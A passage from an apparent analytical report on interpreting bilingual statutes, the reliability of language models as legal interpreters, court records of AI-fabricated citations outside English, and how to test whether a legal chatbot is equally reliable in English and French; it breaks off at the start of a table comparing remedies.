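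Salembier (2003) goes further and calls the shared meaning rule largely ineffective and potentially misleading. Courts still apply it, but not mechanically. Sullivan reports that courts in later judgments acknowledge that other evidence can defeat the narrower meaning, and that some attribute *Daoust* to the principle of reading criminal statutes narrowly. In *Khosa* (2009), a majority of the Supreme Court went straight to context and purpose after finding both texts clear.

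The table adds a constitutional case, *R. v. Collins* (1987), on when courts must exclude evidence that the police obtained by violating someone's rights.

| Case | English text | French text | Reading the Supreme Court adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tupper* | Tool "for" house-breaking | Tool that could serve for house-breaking | French, the clearer text |
| *Collins* | Evidence that "would" bring justice into disrepute | Evidence that could do so | French, the easier test for the accused to meet |
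| *Daoust* | Listed acts and any other dealing | Listed acts only | French, the narrower text |
| *Medovarski* | Stay that someone granted | Any stay in effect | English, the narrower text |
| *Khosa* | Court "may" grant relief | Wording that suggests a duty | English, based on context and purpose |

These five prominent cases show that a tool could not avoid errors by always using the French text or always choosing the narrower one. An English-only answer in *Collins* would have overstated what was required to exclude the evidence, and a French-only answer in *Khosa* would have implied that relief was guaranteed when the court was free to refuse it. The cases can't show how often each language prevails.

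Canada's two legal traditions add a further complication, which Justice Julie Thorburn of Ontario's Court of Appeal discusses in an address on bilingual and bijural interpretation (Thorburn, 2026). Under section 8.2 of the federal Interpretation Act, when a provision contains both civil-law and common-law terms, the civil-law term applies in Quebec and the common-law term applies elsewhere. An English speaker in Montreal and one in Toronto may therefore need different words from the same English sentence. A tool has to know the user's province as well as read both texts.

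### Hong Kong, the European Union, Wales and Ireland

Hong Kong also treats its two texts as equally authentic, but its courts take the steps in a different order. Section 10B of the Interpretation and General Clauses Ordinance presumes that the English and Chinese texts have the same meaning. If they seem to differ, the court first applies the ordinary rules of interpretation. If those rules do not resolve the difference, it adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the ordinance's object and purposes.

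The section contains no preference for the narrower text. On facts like those in *Daoust*, a Hong Kong court might have given more weight to evidence that the legislature wanted a broad offence, though it would also have considered the usual caution about extending criminal statutes. A model that has learned the Canadian method could therefore reach the wrong answer in Hong Kong, even with both texts in the prompt.

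The European Union has 24 official languages. Its Court of Justice held in *CILFIT* (1982) that all language versions of EU law are equally authentic and that interpreting a provision involves comparing them. The case concerned when a country's highest court may decide a point of EU law itself instead of referring it to the Court of Justice. In *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), the Court accepted that national judges can't be expected to examine every version, but required them to consider any divergences they know about. Where versions diverge, the Court interprets the provision according to the purpose and general scheme of the rules.

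A model could compare all 24 language versions of an article in seconds, which no national judge could do, but it would have to be reliable in every language. If it misread the Maltese or Irish text, the mistake could look like a real divergence between the versions.

In Wales, section 5 of the Legislation (Wales) Act 2019 gives the Welsh and English texts of a law equal status for all purposes if the law was made in both languages. The section does not set out how to resolve a difference between the texts, so a tool would have no statutory method to follow. Many laws that apply in Wales are Acts of the UK Parliament, whose only official text is in English. A Welsh version of one of these Acts would be only a translation, and a tool would have to label it as one.

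Under Article 25 of Ireland's Constitution, the Irish text prevails over the English if the two conflict. In the English text of Article 12, a citizen may run for president after having "reached his thirty-fifth year", which literally begins on their 34th birthday. The Irish text requires 35 completed years. A system that relied on a literal reading of the English alone would wrongly treat a 34-year-old as eligible.

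Priority rules make conflicts easier to settle, as Salembier notes, but a tool still has to identify when they apply. For ordinary Irish Acts, the Irish text prevails only if the president signed the Act in both languages. Parliament passes most Acts in English, and the Irish version follows as an official translation, so always relying on the Irish text would also be wrong.

### Language models as interpreters

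Some American judges have begun to ask language models what legal words mean. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Newsom reasoned that models can predict how ordinary people use a word because they learn from an enormous range of everyday writing.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 138 scenarios about insurance coverage. In one, a car policy covers accessories "while in or on the car", an accident damages the driver's GPS device, and the model has to decide whether the policy covers the loss. They put each scenario to 14 open-weight models and GPT-4 in nine forms, or 1,242 questions per model. Some forms asked whether the person was covered, others asked whether the person was *not* covered,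 and others offered the same two options in a different order. A consistent interpreter would reach the same conclusion each time. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer.

Slight changes in the question could reverse a model's conclusion. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party with a stake in the outcome could choose the wording that produced the answer it wanted. They also compared the models' answers with those of 1,338 American English speakers who had judged the same scenarios. The correlation was moderate at best, and for some models it appeared only with certain wordings.

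The models tested are old by late-2026 standards, and they had to answer in one word without reasoning first. Newer models that reason before answering may be more consistent. The study also covered only insurance contracts in English, so it offers no direct evidence about statutes in two languages. It does suggest that translating a question could change a model's answer, because translation changes the wording far more than adding "not" or swapping two options.

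*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises the more basic objection that asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes there is one correct answer. Bilingual statutes make that assumption even harder to defend. A model might correctly report that English speakers call a rock lobster a lobster and that French speakers do not call it a *homard*, but neither answer would settle what the tariff covers.

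A model can also give different answers to the same question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) asked several models which side should win in 500 difficult legal disputes, repeating each question 20 times. Claude 3.5's answer changed at least once on 10.6% of the questions, and Gemini 1.5's on 50.4%.

Any comparison of English and French readings has to allow for variation in a model's answers to the same question. Suppose a model favors the tenant in 70% of its answers, whichever language it reads. One English answer and one French answer will then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) by chance. A researcher who asked only once in each language could mistake this for a difference between the English and French texts.

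### A test with one version, the other and both

The experiments on query language and on search gave models one language version of a law at a time, so they could not show whether a model notices that two official texts differ, or what it does next. A test could start from provisions already disputed in court. Sullivan's article alone cites about fifteen Canadian cases on bilingual interpretation, and Hong Kong and the EU could supply more.

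For each provision, the model would receive a short set of facts and the text as it stood at the time, in English, in French, or in both. Each version of the test would be run several times. In the pawnshop case, a model that reads well should conclude from the English text alone that the defendants are guilty, or at least that they might be. Given both texts, it should notice that the French lacks the catch-all and explain why the buyer might escape conviction.

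In the single-version runs, a model given only the English text of section 462.31 can't detect what the French omits, so it would be unfair to expect it to reach the Supreme Court's conclusion. The best response would explain the English text and warn that the French version has equal force. Scoring that warning separately would be useful because many real tools retrieve only one version.

For the runs with both texts, graders could separately record whether the model identified the discrepancy, stated the common meaning correctly, and applied the right jurisdiction's rule. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish a model that misreads French from one that reads both texts well but always picks the narrower one.

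Famous cases are also hard to use in a test, because a model may remember the result of *Daoust* without comparing the two texts. Lawyers could instead write new provisions with the same kinds of discrepancy, such as a catch-all missing from one version, or a "may" in one version where the other imposes a duty. The test would also need pairs with no meaningful difference, because otherwise a model that reported a conflict every time would get full marks for detecting conflicts.

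### How often the versions differ

Most sections probably mean the same thing in both languages, so a one-language answer should usually be correct. The legal database vLex lists 144 later cases that cite *Daoust*, and the most recent one it displays is from 2022. That is about eight a year, and some of them cite the judgment for its ruling on money laundering rather than its method for reading bilingual statutes.

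But court cases are a poor measure of how common discrepancies are. Most people never compare the texts, and a discrepancy reaches a judge only if someone notices it, it affects the outcome, and the dispute is worth the cost of litigation. The words had been missing from section 462.31 for years before the Supreme Court ruled on the discrepancy.

Parliament's own corrections could provide a better estimate. In the amendment history, an F marks changes to the French text only, such as the 2005 change, and an E marks changes to the English text only. The definitions section that precedes the laundering offence received one amendment of each kind in 2001. Researchers could count these marks across all federal statutes and have bilingual lawyers sort a sample into changes of substance and corrections of grammar or style. The count would still miss every discrepancy that Parliament has not found.

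A low rate of discrepancies that matter would make automatic warnings less useful. If 20 of 1,000 sections contained one, a model that detected 90% of them but raised a false alarm on 5% of the other 980 sections would flag 18 real discrepancies and raise 49 false alarms. Only about a quarter of its warnings would be right, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

A legal tool could avoid some one-language misreadings by showing both official texts whenever it quotes a bilingual statute, even if the model detects no conflict. A bilingual lawyer could then compare them quickly. A tenant in Moncton who reads only French would still have to rely on the model's comparison.

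## Fabricated citations in court records outside English

Court records show how often judges notice invented authorities in filings. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected rulings about them from around the world since April 2025 in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). When Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on October 12, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases (68%) came from the United States (Vaquill, 2026).

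### What the database records

Charlotin includes a case if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material, and discussed it more than in passing. An accusation from the opposing side is not enough, though some included rulings mention AI use that was alleged but not confirmed. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of penalties.

Each entry gives the court, the date, who used AI, the tool, the outcome and any fine. Charlotin also codes the type of error (fabrication, false quotation, misrepresentation or outdated material) and the type of material, such as case law, a legal norm or a scholarly work. The tool is usually unknown. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list it only as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

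Charlotin's database has no field for language, but its oldest entry as of May 2026 was from a Portuguese-speaking court. Charlotin records that in April 2023, two months before the well-known American case *Mata v. Avianca*, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais over a filing that came with a fable co-written with ChatGPT. He coded the fable as a fabricated exhibit, so not every entry concerns a citation.

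### Entries by language

The location of the court gives a rough idea of the language. The table sorts 179 entries from four periods this way.

| Dates of rulings | Entries | United States | Other courts working in English | Hebrew | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 14–June 1, 2025 | 29 | 18 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| January 9–23, 2026 | 50 | 44 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| April 22–May 6, 2026 | 50 | 46 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
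| May 19–29, 2026 | 50 | 43 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 179 | 151 | 16 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Only 12 of the 179 entries come from courts that work mainly in a language other than English. Ten of those are Israeli, and the other two are a Spanish entry from Chile and a French one from Quebec. None comes from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong or New Brunswick.

These samples probably understate the share of other languages, because rulings from outside the United States seem to reach the database later. The 2025 entries come from a version of the list published a year after the rulings, and 62% of them are American. The other three groups come from versions published within days of the latest rulings, and 86% to 92% of those entries are American. The database also keeps adding older cases. In late January 2026, Charlotin listed at most 862 rulings from before 2026, but the October figures that Demir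 cites imply 939.

The list also depends on who submits cases. Charlotin credits all six Canadian entries from late May 2026 to one contributor, Courtready. A country without such a contributor could have just as many fabrications but far fewer entries.

Counts differ even for American law in English. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in early June, Charlotin had listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had flagged 889 for suspect citations and Westlaw had flagged 797.

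National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) reports 249 fictitious citations in 138 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and April 13, 2026. Courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 102 of those decisions. The article does not break these figures down by language, so they can't show whether French filings contained more fabrications than English ones.

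### An airplane dispute in Quebec

*Specter Aviation v. Laprade* began with a contract for three helicopters and an airplane in Guinea. The contract named a more valuable plane than the parties had agreed on, according to Digital Watch's *Quebec man fined for using AI-generated evidence in court*. In 2021, arbitrators in Paris ruled that Jean Laprade should have received a Britten-Norman instead of a Beechcraft 300 and had acted in bad faith by diverting the Beechcraft to Quebec, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Specter Aviation Limited v. Laprade*.

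Two aviation companies asked the Quebec Superior Court to make the award enforceable. Laprade, who was 74 and had no lawyer, opposed them with filings that contained eight citations hallucinated by AI, according to the law firm Lavery. On October 1, 2025, Justice Luc Morin ordered him to pay C$5,000 for a substantial breach of procedure. Norton Rose Fulbright (2025), another law firm, calls this Quebec's first reported sanction for improper reliance on AI-generated legal content.

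Morin wrote that Laprade had at best wasted the time of the court and the other side, and at worst knowingly tried to mislead them. Lowrie (2025) reports that Morin also confirmed that Laprade owed the companies nearly C$2.7 million and that they could take back the plane. The invented citations probably did not affect that result, because a Quebec court can refuse to enforce an arbitral award only on a few grounds listed in the Code of Civil Procedure.

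The case does not show that French made the errors more likely. Someone can ask a chatbot in English and file the answer in French, and the judge usually doesn't see the prompt.

Courts have continued to penalize people without lawyers. In *Quebec Appeal Court dings family self-rep $1K plus costs*, Schmitz (2026) reported in August that Quebec's Court of Appeal had ordered a man to pay his ex-wife C$1,000 and her legal costs. He had deliberately cited fake cases from ChatGPT, including invented quotations.

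An arbitrator made similar errors in a dispute between Santé Québec, the province's health agency, and an association of residential care providers. In his 2025 award, he cited three court cases, an arbitral award and an academic article that did not exist, the law firm Gowling WLG reports. He also cited a real labor tribunal decision that did not support his point. The Superior Court set the award aside in April 2026 because the invented references were central to his reasoning, according to BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026).

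Charlotin's database entry for this case lists four fabricated court decisions and one fabricated scholarly work, which matches the invented references. It omits the misused labor decision, so the database may record misstatements less completely than fabrications, even in cases it covers.

### French courts and references that could not be found

The Volokh Conspiracy's *“AI Hallucination Cases,” from Courts All Over the World* (2025) did not name France in May 2025, when the database had 87 cases. French rulings on AI hallucinations began to appear by the end of that year, and Morgan Lewis' *The Risks of Hallucinations and Misuse of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes several.

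On December 18, 2025, a civil court in Périgueux told a party and its lawyer to check in future that references from search engines or AI were not "hallucinations". Eleven days later, the administrative court in Orléans criticized a lawyer for citing case law without checking or producing it, and asked the lawyer to verify future references regardless of their source. In February 2026, the administrative appeal court in Bordeaux repeated the Orléans wording in another case.

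French lawyers normally identify a decision by its court, date and number, not by a case name. Morgan Lewis lists three faults that judges have encountered in citations: the number matches no decision, the court issued no ruling on the cited date, or the decision is real but irrelevant. Looking up the number exposes the first two faults but not the third.

None of these courts imposed a fine. As of March 2026, French judges had not sanctioned any lawyer over AI hallucinations, while American judges had ordered penalties and removed lawyers from cases. This difference also affects how many cases are counted, because a sentence or two of advice in a French judgment is harder to find than an American sanctions order and might not meet Charlotin's requirement of more than a passing mention.

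French judges have also dealt with AI-written filings in which they identified no false citation. The administrative court in Grenoble described a chatbot as "totally unsuitable" for drafting one claim, and the court in Rennes rejected two AI-written filings, one because it was too vague and the other because it had gone to the wrong court. A search for invented cases would miss these rulings, even though AI may have misled the people who filed the claims.

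### A Hebrew legal research tool and two Spanish fines

The most detailed Israeli example is a class action by the Mahala Association against Clalit Health Services and three other respondents. The association's lawyer blamed wrong references on Takdin AI, an AI-enabled legal database. The court found at least eight citations that were fictitious or unrelated to the argument. They included nonexistent sections of the class action law and the procedure rules, and a real decision that another court had overturned. The database had clearly marked that decision as overturned.

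In May 2025, the court struck out the class action, ruled that the lawyer was unfit to represent the group and ordered payments totaling 50,000 shekels. The case shows that a tool built for a country's own legal research can produce false citations, but it isn't enough to establish whether Takdin AI makes more errors than its English-language competitors.

Israel's ten entries in the table don't show that models are especially bad at Hebrew either. The Supreme Court discussed AI hallucinations in two February 2025 rulings, which a judge cited in another case that May, so Israeli judges may have been looking for fabrications months before most French judges. The entries also include small-claims rulings, which some countries rarely publish.

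In Spain, the Superior Court of Justice of the Canary Islands fined a lawyer €420 in February 2026 for an appeal with 48 fabricated citations, according to OECD's *Lawyer Fined for Submitting 48 Fake AI-Generated Legal Citations in Tenerife* (2026). In July, the court fined another lawyer €840 for a brief with more than 25, according to OECD's *Spanish Lawyer Fined for Using AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2026). The larger fine went to the lawyer with fewer fabricated citations, so fines are a poor measure of how much a model invented. Case counts don't measure this either, because a filing with one false citation counts the same as a filing with 48.

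### Why the counts cannot rank languages

A fabrication has to pass through several stages before it becomes an entry:

*recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a fabrication × chance of being caught × chance of being recorded if caught*

Only the number of recorded cases is known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bilingual country's courts receive 10,000 AI-assisted filings in each language.

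| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share with a fabrication | 2% | 4% |
| Filings with a fabrication | 200 | 400 |
| Chance of being caught | 60% | 20% |
| Fabrications caught | 120 | 80 |
| Chance of being recorded if caught | 50% | 50% |
| Recorded cases | 60 | 40 |

French filings are twice as likely to contain a fabrication, but the database has a third fewer French cases than English ones. It also omits the 320 French filings and 80 English filings whose fabrications nobody caught. At these fabrication rates, the database will have more English cases whenever fabrications in English filings are more than twice as likely to be caught as those in French filings.

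A fabricated citation is more likely to be detected if a judge or opposing lawyer can look it up. It is easy to expose if a free database holds every decision of the court it names. If many genuine decisions are missing, or exist only in the other language, a failed search proves little, and a busy judge may not pursue the matter.

Publication affects the last stage. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, many American state trial rulings never reach a searchable database, and the same is probably true in other countries. Charlotin told Robert that he covers the United States well because its court information is more accessible.

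Legal systems also differ in how much they depend on earlier cases. heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* notes that invented rulings are a particular problem in Anglo-American law, which relies heavily on precedent. A lawyer in a civil-law country may cite more code articles and fewer judgments, which leaves fewer chances for a chatbot to invent a case. It could still cite the wrong article, but a judge might correct this as an ordinary legal mistake without suspecting AI.

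Even the true share of filings with a fabrication would not measure the models' error rate, because people can remove false citations before they file. If English speakers have better tools for checking, their filings will contain fewer false citations than French ones even when the models invent them equally often in both languages. The share of filers without lawyers matters too, since they were responsible for 82% of the Canadian decisions in National Magazine's count and 59% of the American entries in Vaquill's.

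Trends over time are also uncertain. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. The decline may be real, but late additions will raise the more recent figures. If non-English rulings take longer to be added, an early comparison would also show a steeper fall in other languages than in English.

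Researchers could avoid the detection problem by checking every citation in a random sample of filings. They would need about 1,100 filings in each language to reliably distinguish a rate of 2% from a rate of 4%.

### What citation checkers cover

Automated checkers could catch more fabricated citations, but the best-documented checkers are for American law in English. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free tools from the Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener. These tools can help check an American citation, but an American collection would not normally include a French judgment.

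Liu and colleagues inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested how well AI systems found them. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search for the cited cases, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right, was only 55.0%, so about 41% of its warnings were right. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Liu and colleagues warn that people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage.

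A checker that relied only on A2AJ's open dataset could not confirm any decision from the provincial courts of Quebec or New Brunswick. The safest response to a missing citation would be "not found in this collection" rather than "fabricated", so that the user knows to look elsewhere.

Macintosh Zheng, a former commercial litigator in Toronto, is developing CaseCheck, a tool to verify legal citations. Charlotin's checker, PelAIkan, found at least two fabrications in an American filing after the court had not determined whether there were any. Neither tool appears to have a published comparison of its accuracy in English and French, and checkers for Spanish and Hebrew appear to lack such comparisons too. For Arabic, Alrajeh's index covers only one Saudi statute and no case law.

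A checker also needs a collection free of fabrications. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of ChatGPT's invented cases to his ruling, and Westlaw and Lexis initially loaded the invented case's full text, with links to other fake cases. They removed the text within days and now add warnings to rulings that discuss suspect citations. A free database in another language may not have the staff to do this. If it keeps a fake citation as searchable text, a simple checker could find the citation and mark it as genuine.

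## What equal reliability would require

Court records can't show whether a legal AI tool works equally well in two languages, so someone has to test the tool directly and decide what "equally well" means. Suppose New Brunswick's government commissioned a legal chatbot for tenants and wanted it to be equally reliable in English and French. It could set any of these standards:

- The same share of the chatbot's citations are fabrications in both languages.
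- The chatbot answers the same share of questions correctly.
- Its collection holds the same share of the relevant law.
- It reaches a fixed minimum score in each language, however large the gap between them.

A chatbot could meet any one of these and still serve French speakers much worse.

### Equal fabrication and equal accuracy

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the chatbot receives the same 100 questions in each language. Every question has an answer in the law, each of the chatbot's answers contains one citation, and every wrong citation counts as a fabrication.

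| | English | French at first | French with more refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72 | 63 | 40 |
| Fabrications | 18 | 27 | 10 |
| Refusals | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Fabrications per citation given | 20% | 30% | 20% |

At first, the chatbot fabricates citations more often in French. The developer then makes it refuse French questions when its confidence is low, which removes 17 fabrications but also 23 correct answers. The chatbot now fabricates 20% of its citations in each language, but English speakers get correct answers to 72 of every 100 questions and French speakers to only 40.

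The change still helps French speakers if a false citation does more than about 1.35 times as much harm as a correct answer does good (23 ÷ 17), which is plausible for someone about to file a claim. But if low-confidence answers do more harm than good in French, they probably do in English too, and the developer should apply the same cutoff to both languages.

Requiring an equal share of correct answers would expose the extra refusals, but it ignores what happens to the other questions. A chatbot could answer 72 questions correctly in each language, refuse the remaining 28 in English, and invent an authority for all 28 in French. In this example, every question has one of three outcomes:

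*correct answers + fabrications + refusals = 100*

If two of these numbers are the same in both languages, the third must be too. A test should therefore compare correct answers and fabrications, each as a share of all questions. If misstatements are counted as a separate outcome, the test would have to compare three numbers.

In its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) suggests training models for "equalized odds" as one safeguard against discrimination. This means similar true positive and false positive rates across groups. For a legal chatbot, the true positive rate could be the share of answerable questions for which it cites the right authority. The false positive rate could be the share of trap questions, which have no valid answer, for which it cites something anyway.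 Wrong citations on answerable questions would still need a separate count.

### Equal coverage

Coverage can be equal for statutes but very unequal for case law. Department of Justice Canada's *Environmental Scan*, an old survey of lawyers who practiced in English in Quebec, found that 86% of those who answered about divorce cases considered legislation accessible in English, but only 29% considered case law accessible. Judging by the percentages, only about 14 lawyers answered those questions. Still, one would expect this pattern where the legislature publishes in two languages and judges mostly write in one.

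Coverage percentages can also be equal when one language has far fewer decisions than the other. If a province's courts had issued 5,000 decisions in English and 100 in French, a collection with 95% of each would hold 4,750 in English and 95 in French. It would be more useful to measure how often the collection holds an authority that answers a user's question, in a language the user can read.

A French interface does not make up for a lack of French sources. According to Lenczner Slaght's *Non* (2026), the Federal Court noted in its ruling on the Supreme Court of Canada's old decisions that the Supreme Court's website had bilingual menus, search tools and help pages, even though the decisions were in one language. A chatbot with French buttons and fluent French prose could likewise rely on an almost entirely English collection.

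### Levelling down

A provider can also make its tool equally reliable in two languages by lowering its reliability in the better one. The Supreme Court of Canada's registry did something similar in 2024 when it removed the untranslated pre-1970 decisions from the court's website. According to Schmitz, the registry announced that only translated judgments would appear there from then on.

In National Magazine's *Translation turmoil at the Supreme Court*, Emmett Macfarlane, a University of Waterloo professor who studies the court, called the removal of the decisions unfortunate and unnecessary because public access matters even when a decision is only in English. Eugene Meehan, an Ottawa lawyer, considered the registry's overall response reasonable and proportionate because the court had also promised to translate significant decisions. But the court could have added those translations and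 left the English texts online.

The harm was limited because other databases still held the decisions. But if the Federal Court's ruling survives the appeal, the registry was not legally required to remove them.

An AI developer could narrow the gap between English and French by blocking English questions about case law instead of improving the poor French answers. A government could prevent this with a rule against updates that narrow the gap by lowering a language's score.

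A minimum score would also rule out tools that are equally bad in both languages. If it required at least 80 correct answers and at most 5 fabrications per 100 questions, the chatbot in the table would fail in both. But a minimum alone would allow 98 correct answers in English and 80 in French. A company that could not meet the minimum in French might also drop French.

The best standard would probably set a minimum level of reliability in each language, limit the gaps between languages in correct answers and fabrications, and require the provider to keep offering both languages. The exact numbers should depend on what people use the tool for. More errors are acceptable in a tool that helps people find a tenancy form than in one that tells them whether they can appeal a deportation.

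### Canadian law on equal service

In *R. v. Beaulac* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada considered what it means for a public service to be equal in two languages. A man charged with murder in British Columbia had asked for a judge and jury who spoke both English and French. He was refused, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld the refusal solely because he could speak English. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that his English was irrelevant because the choice of language exists to give the accused equal access to a public service, which is a separate matter from the right to a fair trial. It also held that "mere administrative inconvenience" was not a reason to refuse.

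By the same reasoning, a public body could not excuse a poor French chatbot because most French speakers in Moncton can also ask in English. *Beaulac* concerned a right under the Criminal Code, but the Court's general remarks on language rights apply more broadly. A Government of Canada (2017) publication quotes the Court's statement that these rights "can only be enjoyed if the means are provided". According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 16 and 16.1*, the case established substantive equality as the correct norm in Canadian law.

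Formal equality means giving both language groups an identical service, while substantive equality means giving them service of the same quality, even if the provider must treat them differently. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Analytical Grid (Substantive Equality)*, a guide for federal departments, gives the example of job-search workshops. If the minority group needs more help with basic literacy and résumés, the department should change the content for that group. Running the same software with the same settings in both languages would be formal equality, but substantive equality might require an extra step for French users, such as summarizing an English-only decision in French.

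*DesRochers v. Canada* (2009) concerned a development corporation that Industry Canada funded to support businesses in a rural part of Ontario. French speakers there set up their own organization because they found the corporation's services inadequate. According to York University's *SCC Provides Guidance on Language Equality* (2009), the Supreme Court held that equal quality may require different content for each language group, and that a court has to compare the two services to decide whether their quality is equal.

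The Court also set two limits relevant to AI: the Official Languages Act does not require any minimum level of quality, and different results for the two communities do not prove a breach. *Substantive Equality of Official Languages* (2019), a Government of Canada guide to the principle, states the first limit directly: "A service can be equally bad in both languages." A government that wants a minimum score for its chatbot would therefore have to add one itself.

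A department might use the other limit to argue that a higher French error rate is only a difference in results. That argument seems weak because the results in *DesRochers* were economic outcomes, which depend on much more than the service, whereas the accuracy of a legal answer is part of the service itself. The 2019 guide also states that what counts is quality at the point where a person receives the service. No court appears to have decided this question for AI.

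### What binds AI companies

The service duties in Canada's Official Languages Act apply to federal institutions. Hudon (2025) explains in *Official Languages in the Federal Public Service* that these duties have expressly covered electronic and virtual services since 2023. Head offices must serve the public in both languages, but many local offices must do so only where there is significant demand.

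A department can't avoid these duties by hiring a company. According to the Treasury Board guide, section 25 of the Act requires the department to ensure that a third party acting on its behalf provides the service in both languages, and people can complain about the department or take it to court if this does not happen. The company's own obligations would come mainly from its contract. If the tenant in Moncton uses a general chatbot that no government commissioned, these duties do not apply.

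A separate Canadian law covers the use of French in federally regulated private businesses, such as banks and airlines. As of November 2025, it still needed a cabinet order to take effect, and it would probably not cover most AI companies. A chatbot from New Brunswick's government would fall under the province's language law instead of the federal Act.

Recent guidance on AI in courts also mostly doesn't apply to private companies. UNESCO's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* (2025) offer recommendations, and CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes their audience as judicial institutions and individual judges. CEPEJ's guidelines, addressed to justice authorities and legal professionals, are more specific about what a tool should do. They recommend automatic validation of legal citations, alerts for content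 the tool can't verify, and regular bias audits. They also suggest that custom court tools handle several languages, and note that the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination based on language.

CEPEJ expects courts to control companies through contracts. Its list of contract terms covers data protection, liability and security audits, but not accuracy in each language, which a bilingual court would have to add. Such terms could affect many products. In CEPEJ's October 2025 survey, 46% of 33 respondents confirmed that courts in their country used generative AI, and 74% of those reported the use of standard products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT.

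The EU's AI Act binds companies directly. CEPEJ notes that the Act sets strict requirements for tools that help judicial authorities research and apply the law, which it classifies as high-risk. A chatbot used by a tenant would not be in that category, and the classification does not itself require equal accuracy in two languages.

Hudon reports that Canada's language commissioner considers it risky for federal services to communicate with the public using AI unless a qualified person checks the output. The commissioner also says departments need to keep both official languages in mind to reduce bias. Complaints to the commissioner are unlikely to reveal a language gap because each one must concern a specific incident. A French speaker who receives a wrong answer can't tell whether the chatbot makes that kind of error more often in French without testing it on many questions.

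### A usable test

Alrajeh's benchmark is a good starting point because it has parallel questions, official texts and traps. A test for a bilingual jurisdiction could extend it as follows:

1. Jurists write half of the questions in each language. A second jurist, who works in the other language, then writes the matching version. This avoids making one language a translation throughout, as in the Canadian and Belgian tests.
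2. The jurists record the authorities that answer each question, using the official text in each language and every accepted citation form. They label decisions that exist in only one language so that graders can score them separately.
3. About a quarter of the questions are traps. Some ask about a repealed section, for example, and others about a court decision that never existed. A second jurist checks that no current law answers them.
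4. The tool answers every question in both languages, with the same settings and on the same day.
5. Testers check whether the collection contains the right authority and whether the search found it. They also give the model the right text directly and score that answer separately.
6. Two bilingual jurists grade both versions of each answer as correct, a misstatement, a fabrication or an abstention.

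The fifth step matters because the final answer alone doesn't show which part of the system failed. If the French answers become as good as the English ones once the model has the right text, the developer should work on the collection or the search. If they remain worse, the model has trouble reading the law or stating it in French.

An evaluation should score abstentions on traps separately from abstentions on answerable questions. Alrajeh counted an abstention as correct on a trap and incorrect on an answerable question, but reported abstentions on answerable questions separately from other errors because abstaining is safer than fabricating. The results should report every score by language, along with the model version and the number of answers.

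### How many questions

A test with too few questions will probably miss a real gap. The usual estimate for comparing two independent groups is

*answers per language = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the fabrication rates in the two languages. The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. For rates of 20% and 25%, the result is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 answers per language.

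| Fabrication rate in English | Fabrication rate in French | Answers needed per language |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,210 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 |

With only 100 answers per language, a test would detect the gap between 20% and 25% about 14% of the time. The table also shows that tests need more answers as models improve, because the remaining gaps are smaller.

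Asking the same questions in both languages can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose the tool fabricates in both languages on 15% of the questions, only in English on 5%, and only in French on 10%. The totals are still 20% for English and 25% for French, but the questions on which the tool fails in both languages no longer add noise to the comparison. About 470 questions would be enough, which means 940 answers instead of 2,180. If failures in the two languages were unrelated, pairing the questions would barely reduce the number of answers needed.

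Refusals further increase the number of questions needed when the rate is per citation. Testing a tool that refused half of its French questions would take about 2,180 questions to produce 1,090 citations. Questions about the same statute also tend to succeed or fail together, so 50 questions on one act provide less information than 50 on different acts.

To claim that a tool is equally reliable in both languages, a company should have to show that the gap between them is smaller than a set limit. Accepting a result of "no significant difference" as proof would reward companies for running small tests, which are less likely to detect a gap. If the true fabrication rate is 20% in both languages, an unpaired test needs about 1,100 answers per language for an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of 5 percentage points in either direction.

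### Comparing the remedies

The main remedies improve different parts of the chain from coverage to retrieval to a faithful statement of the law.

| Remedy | Coverage | Retrieval | Faithful statement |
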